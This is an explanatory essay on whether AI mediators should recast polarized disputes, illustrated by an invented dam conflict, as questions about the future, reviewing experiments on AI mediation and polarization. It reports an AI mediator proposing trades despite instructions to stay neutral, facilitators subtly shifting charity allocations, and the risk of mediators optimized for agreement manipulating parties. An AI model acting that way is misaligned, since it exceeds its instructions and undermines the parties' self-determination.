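# Should AI Mediators Turn Polarized Disputes into Questions about the Future?

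## What a mediator does, and three ways to change the question

In mediation, a third party helps people in a dispute talk and, if they want, reach their own agreement. Divorcing couples use it, and so do governments trying to end wars. The third party has always been a person, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now follow an argument between several people and write a sensible reply, and researchers have begun to try them in the role. An AI mediator is a language-model system that helps people in a dispute talk or agree but has no power to decide the dispute.

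Any mediator has to choose what to ask. One option is to keep the parties' own question, which in a heated dispute tends to be about who is right. Another is to ask about the future, such as what the parties want their town, company or river to be like in twenty years. Human mediators have long leaned towards questions about the future. Whether an AI mediator should do the same depends on how such questions affect people and what the questions leave out.

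### No power to decide

A mediator, unlike a judge or an arbitrator, cannot decide a dispute. The United Nations convention on mediated commercial settlements, which opened for signature in Singapore in 2019, defines a mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution upon the parties". Some mediators suggest terms, a style practitioners call evaluative mediation, but either party can reject the terms and leave.

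A mediator doesn't issue a ruling; the parties decide for themselves, which is called party self-determination. Under the American Bar Association, American Arbitration Association and Association for Conflict Resolution's *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), each party makes free and informed choices about the outcome and the process, including who mediates, how the sessions run and when to leave. A mediator may not undermine those choices to get a higher settlement rate. This rule is especially relevant to AI mediators, because the number of agreements reached is the obvious measure to train or score them on.

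The same code requires impartiality, which it defines as freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice, and it tells mediators to withdraw if they cannot manage it. In the United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012), an impartial mediator runs a balanced process and has no material interest in the result, but need not be without values. A UN mediator cannot endorse an amnesty for genocide, for example, and should make that clear to the parties. (Neutrality in the narrower sense of not favouring a side is something one can test, in the mediator's conduct, in the parties' eyes and in the result.)

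The UN also gives mediators considerable freedom to propose procedure, and a smaller, varying degree of freedom to propose substance. Changing the question may be a matter of substance, even though it looks procedural, if one version of the question is easier for one side to win.

### Reframing in ordinary practice

Reframing means restating a dispute as a different question so that the parties consider it differently. Mediators mostly do this one sentence at a time. *Reframing to Resolve Conflict*, a handout from Minnesota's state mediation office (OCDR), describes the usual method. The mediator listens, works out the needs and concerns behind the speaker's words, and paraphrases them without the extreme language, trying again until the speaker agrees that the paraphrase is right. For example, if an employee fumes that two colleagues get away with ignoring rules they don't even know, the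 mediator might say that following the rules seems to matter to the employee, suggest that this may be about fairness, and ask whether that is correct.

A stronger form moves attention to something else. *Reframing and Refocusing* (2022), a handout from the US Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, calls this refocusing. In one of its examples, somebody declares a team totally incompetent, and the facilitator asks what specifically fell short of expectations. In another, a speaker thinks that a policy was designed to be sexist, and the facilitator offers to talk about how the policy affects people of different genders. That question is gentler and very likely more productive, but it no longer addresses the accusation, which was about what the policy's designers intended.

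Turning people towards the future is one of these ordinary techniques. OCDR advises mediators to frame an issue in terms of the future, not the past. A training manual from MWI (2021) describes the whole job as a progression in which parties arrive with problems from the past, the mediator helps them find their present interests, and together they develop options for an agreement about the future. OCDR also says that reframing does not mean glossing over somebody's real concerns or changing the intent of their words to get a certain outcome.

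### A dam, and other ways to ask about it

In an invented example, farmers in a valley irrigate from the reservoir behind an old dam, and their orchards and mortgages depend on the water. A tribe on the same river holds fishing rights under a treaty. The government violated those rights when it built the dam, which cut the fish off from their spawning grounds. The dam now needs either expensive repairs or removal. The parties ask, "Should the dam come out?" The farmers say no and the tribe says yes.

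An AI mediator could restate the question by temporal distancing, asking people to consider an issue from a later point in time or as something that will take effect later. It might ask, "If a decision about the dam took effect in 30 years, what should that decision be?" or "Looking back from 2056, what would you want the valley's residents to have done?" The horizon is how far ahead the question is set, in this case 30 years. A horizon of five years would make it a very different question, since most of today's farmers would still be paying off today's loans.

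Or the mediator could ask the sides to write scenarios together: "What are the different ways this valley could plausibly look in 2056, and what would lead to each?" A scenario is a plausible story about the future, not a forecast or a proposal, so a farmer can help write one in which the dam is gone without conceding that it should be removed.

In role reversal, a party states or argues the other side's position, or speaks as someone else affected by the dispute. In the dam dispute, the mediator asks a farmer, "Why should the dam come out? Answer so that a member of the tribe would say you got it right," and asks the tribe's delegate to explain in the same way why it should stay. This changes who answers the question about the dam, but not the question itself. Role reversal doesn't have to involve the future, but it can, for instance if the farmer speaks as a member of the tribe born in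 2040.

### Positions and feelings

Any of these questions might change what people think should happen to the dam, or how they feel about the people on the other side of the dispute. Researchers treat these as separate effects.

Issue polarization is the distance between people's positions on a question, measured on a position scale. Suppose everyone in the valley marks a number from 0 (certainly keep the dam) to 100 (certainly remove it). If the farmers average 20 and the tribe averages 90, the gap is 70 points.

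Affective polarization is how much more people dislike the other side than their own. The standard measure is the feeling thermometer. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reprints the wording from the American National Election Study, a long-running survey: ratings above 50 degrees mean a person feels favourable and warm towards a group, ratings below 50 mean the opposite, and 50 is neither warm nor cold. In interviews, Americans gave the opposite party an average of 48 in 1978 and 26 in 2024. Researchers calculate affective polarization by subtracting a person's rating of the other side from their rating of their own. For example, a farmer who gives farmers 80 and the tribe 35 scores 45.

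The thermometer is an imprecise measure. Good Authority points out that a low reading does not necessarily mean hatred, and that people who rate a party may be thinking of its leaders and activists. A farmer rating "the tribe" may be thinking of its lawyers. People who fill in the survey alone also rate the other party about 6 to 8 points lower than people who talk to an interviewer, presumably because they feel less need to be polite.

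Most of this research concerns political parties, while the valley's dispute is about a dam. But *Divided by the vote*, a study of Britain after the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, found that people also form identities around an opinion and dislike those on the other side. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) measure both opinion and animosity on a single issue, an approach that would suit the valley well. They ask people how much they agree with a policy on a five-point scale, then ask for a thermometer rating of someone who disagrees with them about it. They note that a person can hold a strong view without animosity, or a moderate view with a lot of it.

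One experiment separated the two quite clearly. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American adults discuss an issue they chose with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The comparison group talked to a chatbot that posed as a member of their own party and agreed with them. Compared with that group, people whose chatbot posed as a member of the other party and agreed with them ended 5.3 points lower on affective polarization, from a starting average of 47.5, and saw the two parties' positions as 9.6 points closer together. Their own positions did not change. People whose chatbot posed as a member of their own party and disagreed with them also became less polarized, by 3.1 points, but mainly because they felt less warmly towards their own party. Subtracting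 one party's thermometer rating from the other's hides that difference, so a study of the dam dispute should report both ratings. At least four weeks later, almost all of these effects had gone.

*A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) presents a mathematical model of how the two kinds of polarization connect. In the model, animosity always rises when positions spread apart around the boundary between two groups, but it can also rise for other reasons. When voters largely agree on one issue and are split on another, making the divisive issue more salient increases both kinds of polarization. This result comes from a model, not data, but it suggests why a mediator's choice of question might matter before anyone has answered it.

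### Reading an effect size

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into an effect size called *d*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. (The standard deviation describes how widely individuals spread around their group's average.) For groups of similar size, *Meaningful Associations Redux* gives the formula as

$$d = \frac{|\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2|}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2}}$$

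where the $\bar{x}$'s are the averages and the $s$'s the standard deviations.

Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, randomly assigned some Democrats to talk for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical Republican, and others to debate cats versus dogs with a chatbot that had no party. Afterwards the first group rated Republicans at 29.2 degrees on average (standard deviation 22.3), and the second rated them at 17.0 (standard deviation 19.8). Dividing the 12.2-degree gap by the pooled standard deviation of about 21.1 gives a *d* of 0.58. If the ratings follow bell curves, a person picked at random from the first group will rate Republicans more warmly than a person picked at random from the second about 66 times in 100.

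By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls these labels arbitrary, since a reliable drop in suicides would matter a great deal even at a *d* of 0.1. A rating of 29 degrees is still cold, whatever the effect size. *d* also doesn't measure how long an effect lasts. When Lira Luttges and colleagues repeated the comparison with new participants, the immediate *d* was 0.46, but a week later it was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

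### What a trade is worth

A different question can also change the deal. Joint gains are what both parties win together by trading concessions on issues they value differently. In a trial reported in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), people playing the seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey divided 100 points among the issues according to how much each mattered to them. The researchers then scored every settlement by the points each side had won.

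The dam dispute works the same way once it involves more than one issue. Suppose the sides want opposite things on three issues: how much river water goes to irrigation, how freely fish can pass, and how fast the work happens. A side that gets half of what it wants on an issue gets half of that issue's points.

| Issue | Value to farmers | Value to tribe | Halve every issue (farmers / tribe) | Trade water for fish passage (farmers / tribe) |
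|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 60 | 10 | 30 / 5 | 60 / 0 |
| Timetable | 30 | 30 | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 |
| Fish passage | 10 | 60 | 5 / 30 | 0 / 60 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 50 / 50 | 75 / 75 |

Splitting every issue evenly gives each side 50. If the farmers get their way on water, the tribe gets its way on fish passage, and they split only the timetable, each side gets 75. The combined total rises from 100 to 150. No other settlement has a higher total, because water and fish passage each go to the side that values them more, and the timetable is worth 30 in total however they divide it. The question "Should the dam come out?" leaves no room for this trade, since a yes or a no settles every issue at once. Someone has to ask whether pumps could supply the orchards without a dam, or whether a bypass channel could carry fish around one.

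Real disputes may offer less room for trades. Hale and Gratch measure this room, which they call integrative potential, as one minus the cosine similarity of the two sides' point lists. It is 0 when both sides spread their points identically and 1 when they care about entirely different issues. For the valley, it is 1 − 2,100/4,600, or about 0.54. For the buyer's points and the average seller's points in the jersey dispute, it is roughly 0.08, because both sides cared most about the refund.

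### The case for and the case against

Supporters of future questions observe that people in a dispute get stuck. When Beacock and Saltz (2025), in *Facilitation in the AI Era*, interviewed 22 professional facilitators for Jigsaw, a Google research lab, one said that groups naturally hesitate when they have to move from listing problems to finding solutions. Facilitators often rely on people letting go of earlier concerns as a discussion proceeds, and several wanted tools to help groups picture the long-term consequences of a choice. A question about 2056 gives the farmers and the tribe something to work on besides each other's past conduct. It may bring out wishes they share, such as a valley their grandchildren can afford to stay in. According to construal-level theory, people think more abstractly about distant things, which could make them less attached to fixed demands. The question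 also divides a yes-or-no fight into issues the sides can trade, and people can answer it without admitting they were wrong.

Opponents of asking about the future begin with the treaty. The tribe's complaint is about the past, and a question about 2056 takes the dam and the broken promise as given. The points table has no row for the treaty either. The United Nations wants peace agreements, where possible, to address past wrongs as well as create a common vision of the future, and a mediator who asks only about the future leaves out the past wrongs. Time spent imagining the valley in 30 years also favors the farmers, who have their water while the tribe has no fish. Beacock and Saltz add that in long conflicts trauma may itself be what blocks discussion, and that hurrying people past the hard work can undermine an agreement's legitimacy. Choosing the question also gives the mediator power.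 The Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service warns that questions which steer people towards the mediator's own view of a solution impair their right to self-determination. An AI mediator that picks whichever question best lowers people's resistance would be close to manipulation, which is influence that gets around a person's judgment instead of engaging it.

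## What AI mediators have achieved in experiments

A farmer and a member of the tribe who talk through an AI mediator may come away calmer whatever it asks them. To tell whether a question about 2056 adds anything, we need to know what AI mediators achieve when they leave the parties' own question unchanged, as they did in nearly every trial so far. The systems in those trials wrote compromise statements, suggested trades, summarized discussions or coached people before they met, and some of this worked.

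### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, call it a "caucus mediator", after human mediators who meet each party privately and then propose something everyone might accept. The members of a group never talk to each other. The system turns what they write into a "group statement" meant to win the endorsement of as many of them as possible.

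A group usually has five members, and the question concerns British public policy, for example whether to lower the voting age to 16. One round takes about 15 minutes. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) studies the voting inside the system and gives the number of statements at each stage.

1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion in private. The average opinion is 65 words long and contains a position and a reason for it.
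2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second model, the personalized reward model, predicts how each person would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by a voting rule called the Schulze method and keeps only the winner. It repeats the drafting and the simulated election until it has four winners.
5. The people rank these four statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.
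6. Each person writes a private critique of that statement. The system drafts revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner, and the people rank the new versions.
7. Each person says whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 2022 language model, which the researchers trained further on data from earlier groups. The training target was endorsement by the group. This is uncomfortably close to training a mediator on its settlement rate, although nobody in these groups had to live with the statement afterwards.

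### A vote among three people

The voting rule determines whose objections count. Suppose two farmers and a delegate from the tribe use the system, and it offers them three statements about the dam. "Repair" says the valley should repair the dam. "Bypass" says the valley should repair the dam only if it also builds a channel to carry fish around it. "Remove" says the valley should remove the dam and use pumps to water the orchards.

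| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer | Repair | Bypass | Remove |
| Second farmer | Repair | Bypass | Remove |
| Delegate | Remove | Bypass | Repair |

The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs. Repair beats Bypass by two votes to one and beats Remove by the same margin, and Bypass beats Remove, also by two to one. As Schulze (2018) shows in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, an option that beats every other option head to head always wins, so the group statement is Repair. (Sometimes no option does this, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, and counts each chain as only as strong as its narrowest victory.)

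Repair is the delegate's last choice, whereas nobody ranked Bypass last. Chooi and colleagues object to the rule because it can produce this kind of result, letting a slight majority override everybody else when the aim is to find common ground. Tessler and colleagues chose it because a language model that drafts 16 statements will produce many near-copies, which would split the vote under some voting rules. The Schulze method prevents this for exact copies. Chooi and colleagues reply with an example in which a model drafts 99 neutral statements that voters find interchangeable and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it.

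They propose a test called the proportional veto core. A coalition can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the other statements, and the bigger the coalition, the smaller the share it needs. In its basic form, a coalition $T$ out of $n$ people blocks a statement if everyone in $T$ prefers a set $S$ of other statements to it, and $S$ makes up a share $\mu(S)$ of all the statements such that

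$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n}$$

The delegate is one person in three, so to block Repair she must prefer more than two thirds of the statements to it. She prefers exactly two thirds, which is not enough. Suppose the system then drafts a fourth statement, "repair the dam now and remove it in 2050", which she ranks second and both farmers rank third. She now prefers three statements out of four to Repair, so she can block it. The farmers are two people in three, so together they can block any statement if they both prefer more than a third of the statements to it. This lets them block Remove and the 2050 statement. Only Bypass is left, whereas the Schulze method would still pick Repair.

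The example also shows how much the outcome depends on which statements are drafted. The delegate gained her veto because a model happened to write a fourth statement. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They tested their method on preferences simulated by ChatGPT, so it is unknown how human groups would respond to it.

### What the Habermas Machine achieved

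Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator, with instructions on writing a good group statement and a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI's statements were about 20 words longer, which helped them, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers corrected for length. The human mediators were amateurs, and the comparison left out the critique stage, in which the AI revises its statement in response to the group's critiques. In three further sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. Groups also ranked revisions that used their critiques above revisions by a version of the system that never saw them, so they were not just favoring whichever statement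 came last.

People's own positions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement in a group as the percentage on one side of the question minus the percentage on the other, so a group that divides 80 to 20 scores 60. After a session with the Habermas Machine, the score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In 75 other groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without mediation, and agreement did not change. So something about the mediated process, beyond exposure to other people's opinions, increased agreement. It may not have been the AI, because people converged about as much in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won.

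The result most relevant to the valley is how much weight minority views received. The researchers converted every opinion and statement into numbers and placed each text on a line running from "agree" to "disagree". They then calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions would fall at the same point as the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. The first statements seem to have leaned towards the majority, and the minority's objections seem to have raised its weight somewhat above its share of the group.

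This is encouraging, but it is an average over many groups, so it guarantees nothing to any particular minority, as Chooi and colleagues point out. It also measures only how far a text leans towards one answer. A statement on the dam could lean 36% of the way to the tribe's position without mentioning the treaty. Although the wording moved towards minorities, participants more often moved towards majorities, with the majority side growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority side in 20% to 26%.

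Tessler and colleagues ran an online citizens' assembly in April and May 2023, with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. The researchers checked whether people had simply followed a slant in the AI's statements and found no evidence of it. Views did not shift on Brexit, which is probably the closest of the nine questions to a heated dispute because Britons have formed rival identities around their votes.

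The experiments used a language model from 2022, and one from 2026 would presumably write better statements. Better statements might not bring people any closer together, though, given how well the amateurs' winning statements did. The participants were also strangers, whose disagreements are easier to mediate than a quarrel, and the researchers screened their questions to avoid provoking offensive comments. The system could not check facts or keep a discussion on topic.

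### A quarrel over a jersey

Hale and Gratch tested AI mediation in a simulated quarrel, the jersey dispute. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes that the wrong one arrived. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. Each has posted a nasty review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, both reviews and any apologies. In the trial, 164 people played the seller, and OpenAI's GPT-4o always played the buyer. An AI mediated 55 of the disputes, people recruited online mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator.

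The AI and human mediators had the same instructions, which were to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible, and to step in if the conversation turned hostile or stalled, the parties misunderstood each other, someone made impossible demands, or a party asked for help. In the AI version, a small model read each new message and rated whether to intervene on a scale from one to ten. If the score was above seven, a larger model, GPT-5, wrote a message. Both kinds of mediator could also see how many points each side had assigned to each issue. Real mediators have to get that information from the parties, who may well distort it.

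The AI intervened about as often as the human mediators (roughly seven times per dispute versus six), but it suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. For example, the AI proposed that the buyer return the jersey and pay for shipping in exchange for a full refund, with both sides posting neutral updates to their reviews. A typical human mediator remarked that both sides would have to make some compromises. The AI was practising evaluative mediation, even though it had been instructed to be neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement.

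The AI mediator did calm the sellers. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the emotions in each seller's messages from zero to one. Negative emotion averaged 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages and 0.18 just after, while positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Neither changed significantly around human mediators' messages, or in unmediated disputes at the moments when the AI would have stepped in. The scores are rough, though. GPT-4.1 agreed moderately with human raters about anger (a correlation of 0.58) but barely at all about sadness (0.10) and fear (0.03), which both count towards the negative score, so the safest reading is that the sellers sounded less angry.

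It is less clear whether the AI also produced better deals. Hale and Gratch tested whether its advantage over human mediators grew when the two sides' priorities left more room for trades. The result for the two sides' combined points had a *p*-value of 0.056. (A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, and researchers customarily want it below 0.05.) The *p*-value was below 0.05 for the sellers' points but not for the buyers'. This analysis compared AI mediators only with human ones, so it doesn't show whether AI mediation produces better deals than no mediation. People walked away without a deal in 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 54% of those with no mediator and 58% of those with a human. With so few disputes, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

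The result also calls for caution because an AI buyer may not hold a grudge the way a person does, and nobody in the experiment had really lost money on a jersey. The human mediators were novices, so the experiment doesn't show how the AI would compare with a professional. Still, the trial is directly relevant to the hope that a question about 2056 will help people find trades. An AI mediator can simply propose the trade, so a question about the future would need to work better than that to justify its drawbacks.

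### Coaching people before they meet

An AI can also work with people before they meet. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss one of these policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by the police. Beforehand, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that took them through three questions, helping them spell out their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral and not to press anyone to change their mind. Others answered the same questions in writing, on their own. The rest watched an unrelated video.

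The groups then talked by text without any AI. Li and colleagues scored their messages on the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed for parliamentary debates and which gives higher scores to speakers who justify their claims, respect counterarguments and look for consensus. Groups whose members had talked to the chatbot scored higher than those who had watched the video (effect size *d* = 0.31), which means that about 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group. They also scored higher than groups whose members had written alone (*d* = 0.27). The benefit came almost entirely from groups whose members disagreed about the policy, where the *d* against the video was 0.38. The chatbot made no difference in groups without opposing views.

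The same language model, Google's Gemma 4, both coached the participants and graded the discussions. If it coached people to write in a style that it tends to grade highly, the scores would overstate the benefit of the coaching. Li and colleagues compared its grades with those of a stronger model and with human checks on 108 messages, and found good agreement, so this bias probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

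The most useful comparison is with participants who wrote alone, with the same questions and the same seven minutes. Their groups did no detectably better than groups who had watched a video, and their positions on the policy became slightly more extreme than those of the video watchers. So putting a good question on a form, such as one about 2056, may achieve little or even backfire if nobody follows up on the answers.

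The chatbot did not obviously push people in any direction. Thirty percent of its users shifted their position at least a little before the discussion, compared with 23% of the writers and 17% of the video watchers. But by the end of the discussion, all three groups had moved about the same amount. The chatbot seems to have prompted some rethinking earlier, which the discussion would have prompted anyway. It also made people feel slightly more empathy for their opponents than solitary writing did (*d* = 0.15).

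### Facilitators that groups like

When an AI joins a conversation, people tend to enjoy it more than they benefit from it. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 879 people, in groups of three, divided $7,200 of real money among charities. Each group held five-minute discussions about how to split a budget between three charities, and groups that agreed more had more influence over where the money went. The first study compared facilitators running on three AI models. The second, with 675 people, compared a facilitator that mostly summarized, one that watched for problems such as premature agreement and asked questions about them, and no facilitator.

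Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, although people clearly preferred having one. Agreement had little room to rise, since half the groups already scored above 91 out of 100 after their first discussion. A more contentious task might have given the AI a better chance to help. But the study also found two problems that agreement scores would not have shown.

The first is that groups with the question-asking facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of their budget than groups with no facilitator, and groups with the summarizer gave it 3.8 points less. Nobody had told the AI to disfavour that charity. Parisi and colleagues suspect, from the transcripts, that the facilitators restated whatever splits people had proposed, including unusual ones, and that the repetition made an outlying number look like a serious option. They hadn't designed the study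 to detect such shifts, so we should treat the exact sizes with some caution. But the mechanism is plausible, and participants would find it very hard to notice. In the valley, a summarizer could do the same thing by repeating one farmer's suggestion that the dam should stay for another 50 years.

Inclusion was the other problem. Many participants praised the facilitators for making sure everyone was heard, but the number of messages was about as unequal in groups with a facilitator as in groups without one, and people wrote slightly fewer messages when an AI was present. One of the models in the first study wrote more than four times as many words as the three humans combined. A mediator that thanks everyone for contributing can make a conversation feel fair without changing who talks, which is a good reason not to judge neutrality only by asking the parties.

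In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups, which had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member saw only some of the facts, which made Myloria look best, but the full set showed that Eldoron was the right choice. Some groups had an AI facilitator that posted every 90 seconds, encouraged everyone to share what they knew and kept a tally of pros and cons. Others had a human doing the same job, a single written reminder to share information, or nothing. The AI got groups to share more facts, mainly by getting the least active members to contribute more. Neither the AI nor the human facilitators significantly improved the groups' choices.

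That result is sobering for mediation, because much of the practice relies on the hope that people will decide better once they have heard everything. The groups in this experiment failed to use much of what they heard, even though they had no quarrel and no reason to hide anything.

Looking for common ground may also go wrong when everyone in the room already leans the same way. In an experiment in the Netherlands, Xia, Wang and colleagues (*Consensus or Diversity?*) compared an AI that summarized points of agreement about climate policy with one that introduced missing perspectives, drawn from a survey of more than 12,000 people. More people moved further in the direction their group already favoured with the first AI than with the second. Only 16 students took part, in four groups, so this is little more than a hypothesis. But it fits a familiar worry about local meetings, which is that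 if five farmers and no members of the tribe turn up to discuss the dam, an AI that looks for common ground will quickly find agreement that leaves out the tribe's views.

### How long the effects last

Tessler, Hale, Li and Parisi, each working with colleagues, measured their outcomes during the session or right after it, but a dispute over a dam lasts for years. Among trials of conversational AI, the most evidence about how long effects last comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues had chatbots pose as Democrats or Republicans with unexpected opinions. They tried to change the same feelings that a mediator would want to change, and they had a large sample. But the experiment wasn't mediation, since each person talked alone with a chatbot that took a side, for no more than four exchanges.

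Almost all the effects had faded by the follow-up survey at least four weeks later. The researchers presented the survey as an unrelated study, and 1,627 people answered it. Only one effect lasted, and a mediator would be unlikely to want it. People whose chatbot had posed as a member of their own party and disagreed with them still saw their party as 3.9 points further from their own position.

Participants also found the unexpected conversations less satisfying, even though the conversations briefly reduced hostility and measures of discussion quality held steady or improved. People's enjoyment was a poor guide to the AI's effect in the charity experiment too, where they liked a facilitator that didn't increase agreement.

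A month is a long time for the effect of a four-exchange chat to last, and mediation normally involves more than that. Parties who sign an agreement are also still bound by it after their warm feelings fade. The result is mainly a reason not to treat a drop in hostility at the end of a session as proof that a mediator has improved a relationship, whether or not the mediator asked about the future.

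### Has anyone varied the time frame?

A few systems have begun to change what people discuss. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, only offered people new wording for their own messages. By contrast, the AI in *Beyond Moderation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, writes consensus statements between rounds of an online political discussion for participants to vote on. It then proposes a focus for the next round so that they can refine and extend any emerging agreement. Participants preferred these conversations and their outcomes, and the effects were strongest for people who had started with the most extreme views. This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing an AI mediator that chooses the question. But the intervention combines the new focus with the consensus statements, so either could explain the results, and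 the AI picks topics based on where agreement is growing, not on whether they concern the future.

To isolate the effect of a future question, researchers would need to randomly assign disputes either to an AI mediator that asks about the present or to one that asks the same question about a later date. A search of arXiv preprints posted since June 2025 found no such trial and only two experiments with AI mediators. In the jersey dispute, Hale and Gratch varied who mediated but not the time frame. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested an AI that prepares people for mediation, using a conflict between roommates and samples of 38 and 22 people. The search did not cover journals or news reports, so it could have missed a trial published elsewhere. For now, evidence on how considering a later date affects people in a dispute has to come from studies without an AI mediator.

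## Deciding whether the past can be set aside

Until someone runs a trial of future questions, a mediator has to judge case by case whether the farmers and the tribe should talk about 2056. Some disputes suit such a question badly, and a mediator can usually find this out beforehand by checking five things:

1. Is there a wrong that nobody has acknowledged?
2. Does delay pay one side?
3. Is a decision or a danger imminent?
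4. Do the parties expect to share a future at all?
5. Is the quarrel really about a present fact?

Nobody has tested these five as a checklist. Experiments have looked at issues relevant to the first, third and fourth, while the second and fifth rest mostly on reasoning about what people in a dispute stand to gain. An AI mediator can put all five to each side privately before it asks the two sides anything together.

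### A wrong that nobody has acknowledged

Suppose that neither the government nor the farmers have ever admitted that building the dam violated the treaty. If the mediator opens with "let us look ahead", the tribe loses its best argument, while the farmers lose nothing because they would rather not discuss the treaty anyway. The proposal sounds procedural, but it makes the tribe concede something before anyone has offered anything in return.

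This failure would probably look like stubbornness. The mediator asks about 2056 and the delegate answers with the year the dam closed the river. The mediator repeats the question and gets the same answer, or a very short one. The farmers take up the question eagerly and start to complain that the tribe is stuck in the past. An AI mediator that tries to keep people on topic would steer the delegate back to 2056, but it should conclude that it changed the topic too early.

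Acknowledging a wrong probably makes people more willing to compromise. *Looking Backward to Move Forward* (Hameiri and Nadler, 2017) reports three field experiments in which Israeli Jews or Palestinians learned that the other side acknowledged their people's suffering (the Holocaust for Jews, and for Palestinians the Nakba, their mass displacement in 1948). Those who learned of a high level of acknowledgement were more willing to make concessions on Jerusalem, borders and the right of return. In a survey, Palestinians who believed that Israelis acknowledged the Nakba also thought a reconciled future more likely. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that talking about the past may make people see a question about the future as worth answering.

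It may matter who acknowledges a wrong. The farmers didn't break the treaty, and they may resent being asked to apologize for it. In an experiment with 115 Israeli Jewish students, some read a speech in which a Palestinian leader acknowledged the persecution of Jews in Europe, and others read one that acknowledged Jewish suffering in the present conflict. Both speeches made the students more willing to forgive, but trust in Palestinian leaders averaged 3.6 out of 7 after the first and 2.6 after the second, which was no higher than after a speech about eating habits. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to trust someone who acknowledges a wrong they had no part in. If so, a farmer could do some good by saying that the government broke its word, without admitting any fault, though the tribe would still want to hear it from the government.

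### Being heard by the other side

A mediator can have one side listen to the other, which is a more modest step than acknowledgement. Bruneau and Saxe (2012), in *The power of being heard*, tested this with 59 Israelis and 65 Palestinians, and in Arizona with 47 white Americans and 76 Mexican immigrants. Some participants wrote about their group's hardships, and a person from the other group, visible over a video link, summarized their writing without commenting on it. Others did the summarizing. In the Middle East, a third set of participants had no partner and instead read an essay from the other side and wrote their own. Participants rated the other group before and after, and the table shows the average change on a 100-point scale.

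| | Wrote and was heard | Summarized the other side | Wrote with no partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinians | +8.2 | +1.5 | −0.05 |
| Israelis | +2.9 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Mexican immigrants | +1.5 | −4.2 | not tested |
| White Americans | +2.9 | +6.8 | not tested |

The Palestinians who wrote with no partner produced essays at least as long as the others, but their attitudes did not change, so the benefit apparently came from having a listener. Among the Palestinians who were heard, attitudes improved most in those who thought their partner had summarized them well. How likeable they found the partner made no difference. Saxe told MIT News that if people feel disregarded and see this as the biggest obstacle to progress, being heard partly addresses it.

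The result is easy to overstate. Only 22 Palestinians were in the condition that worked, and the gain for Mexican immigrants was too small to distinguish from zero. The partners were trained assistants who avoided aggression. A week later, no significant effect remained in either Middle Eastern group. Bruneau and Saxe think differences in power explain why the weaker groups gained more from speaking and the stronger ones from listening, but they did not measure power.

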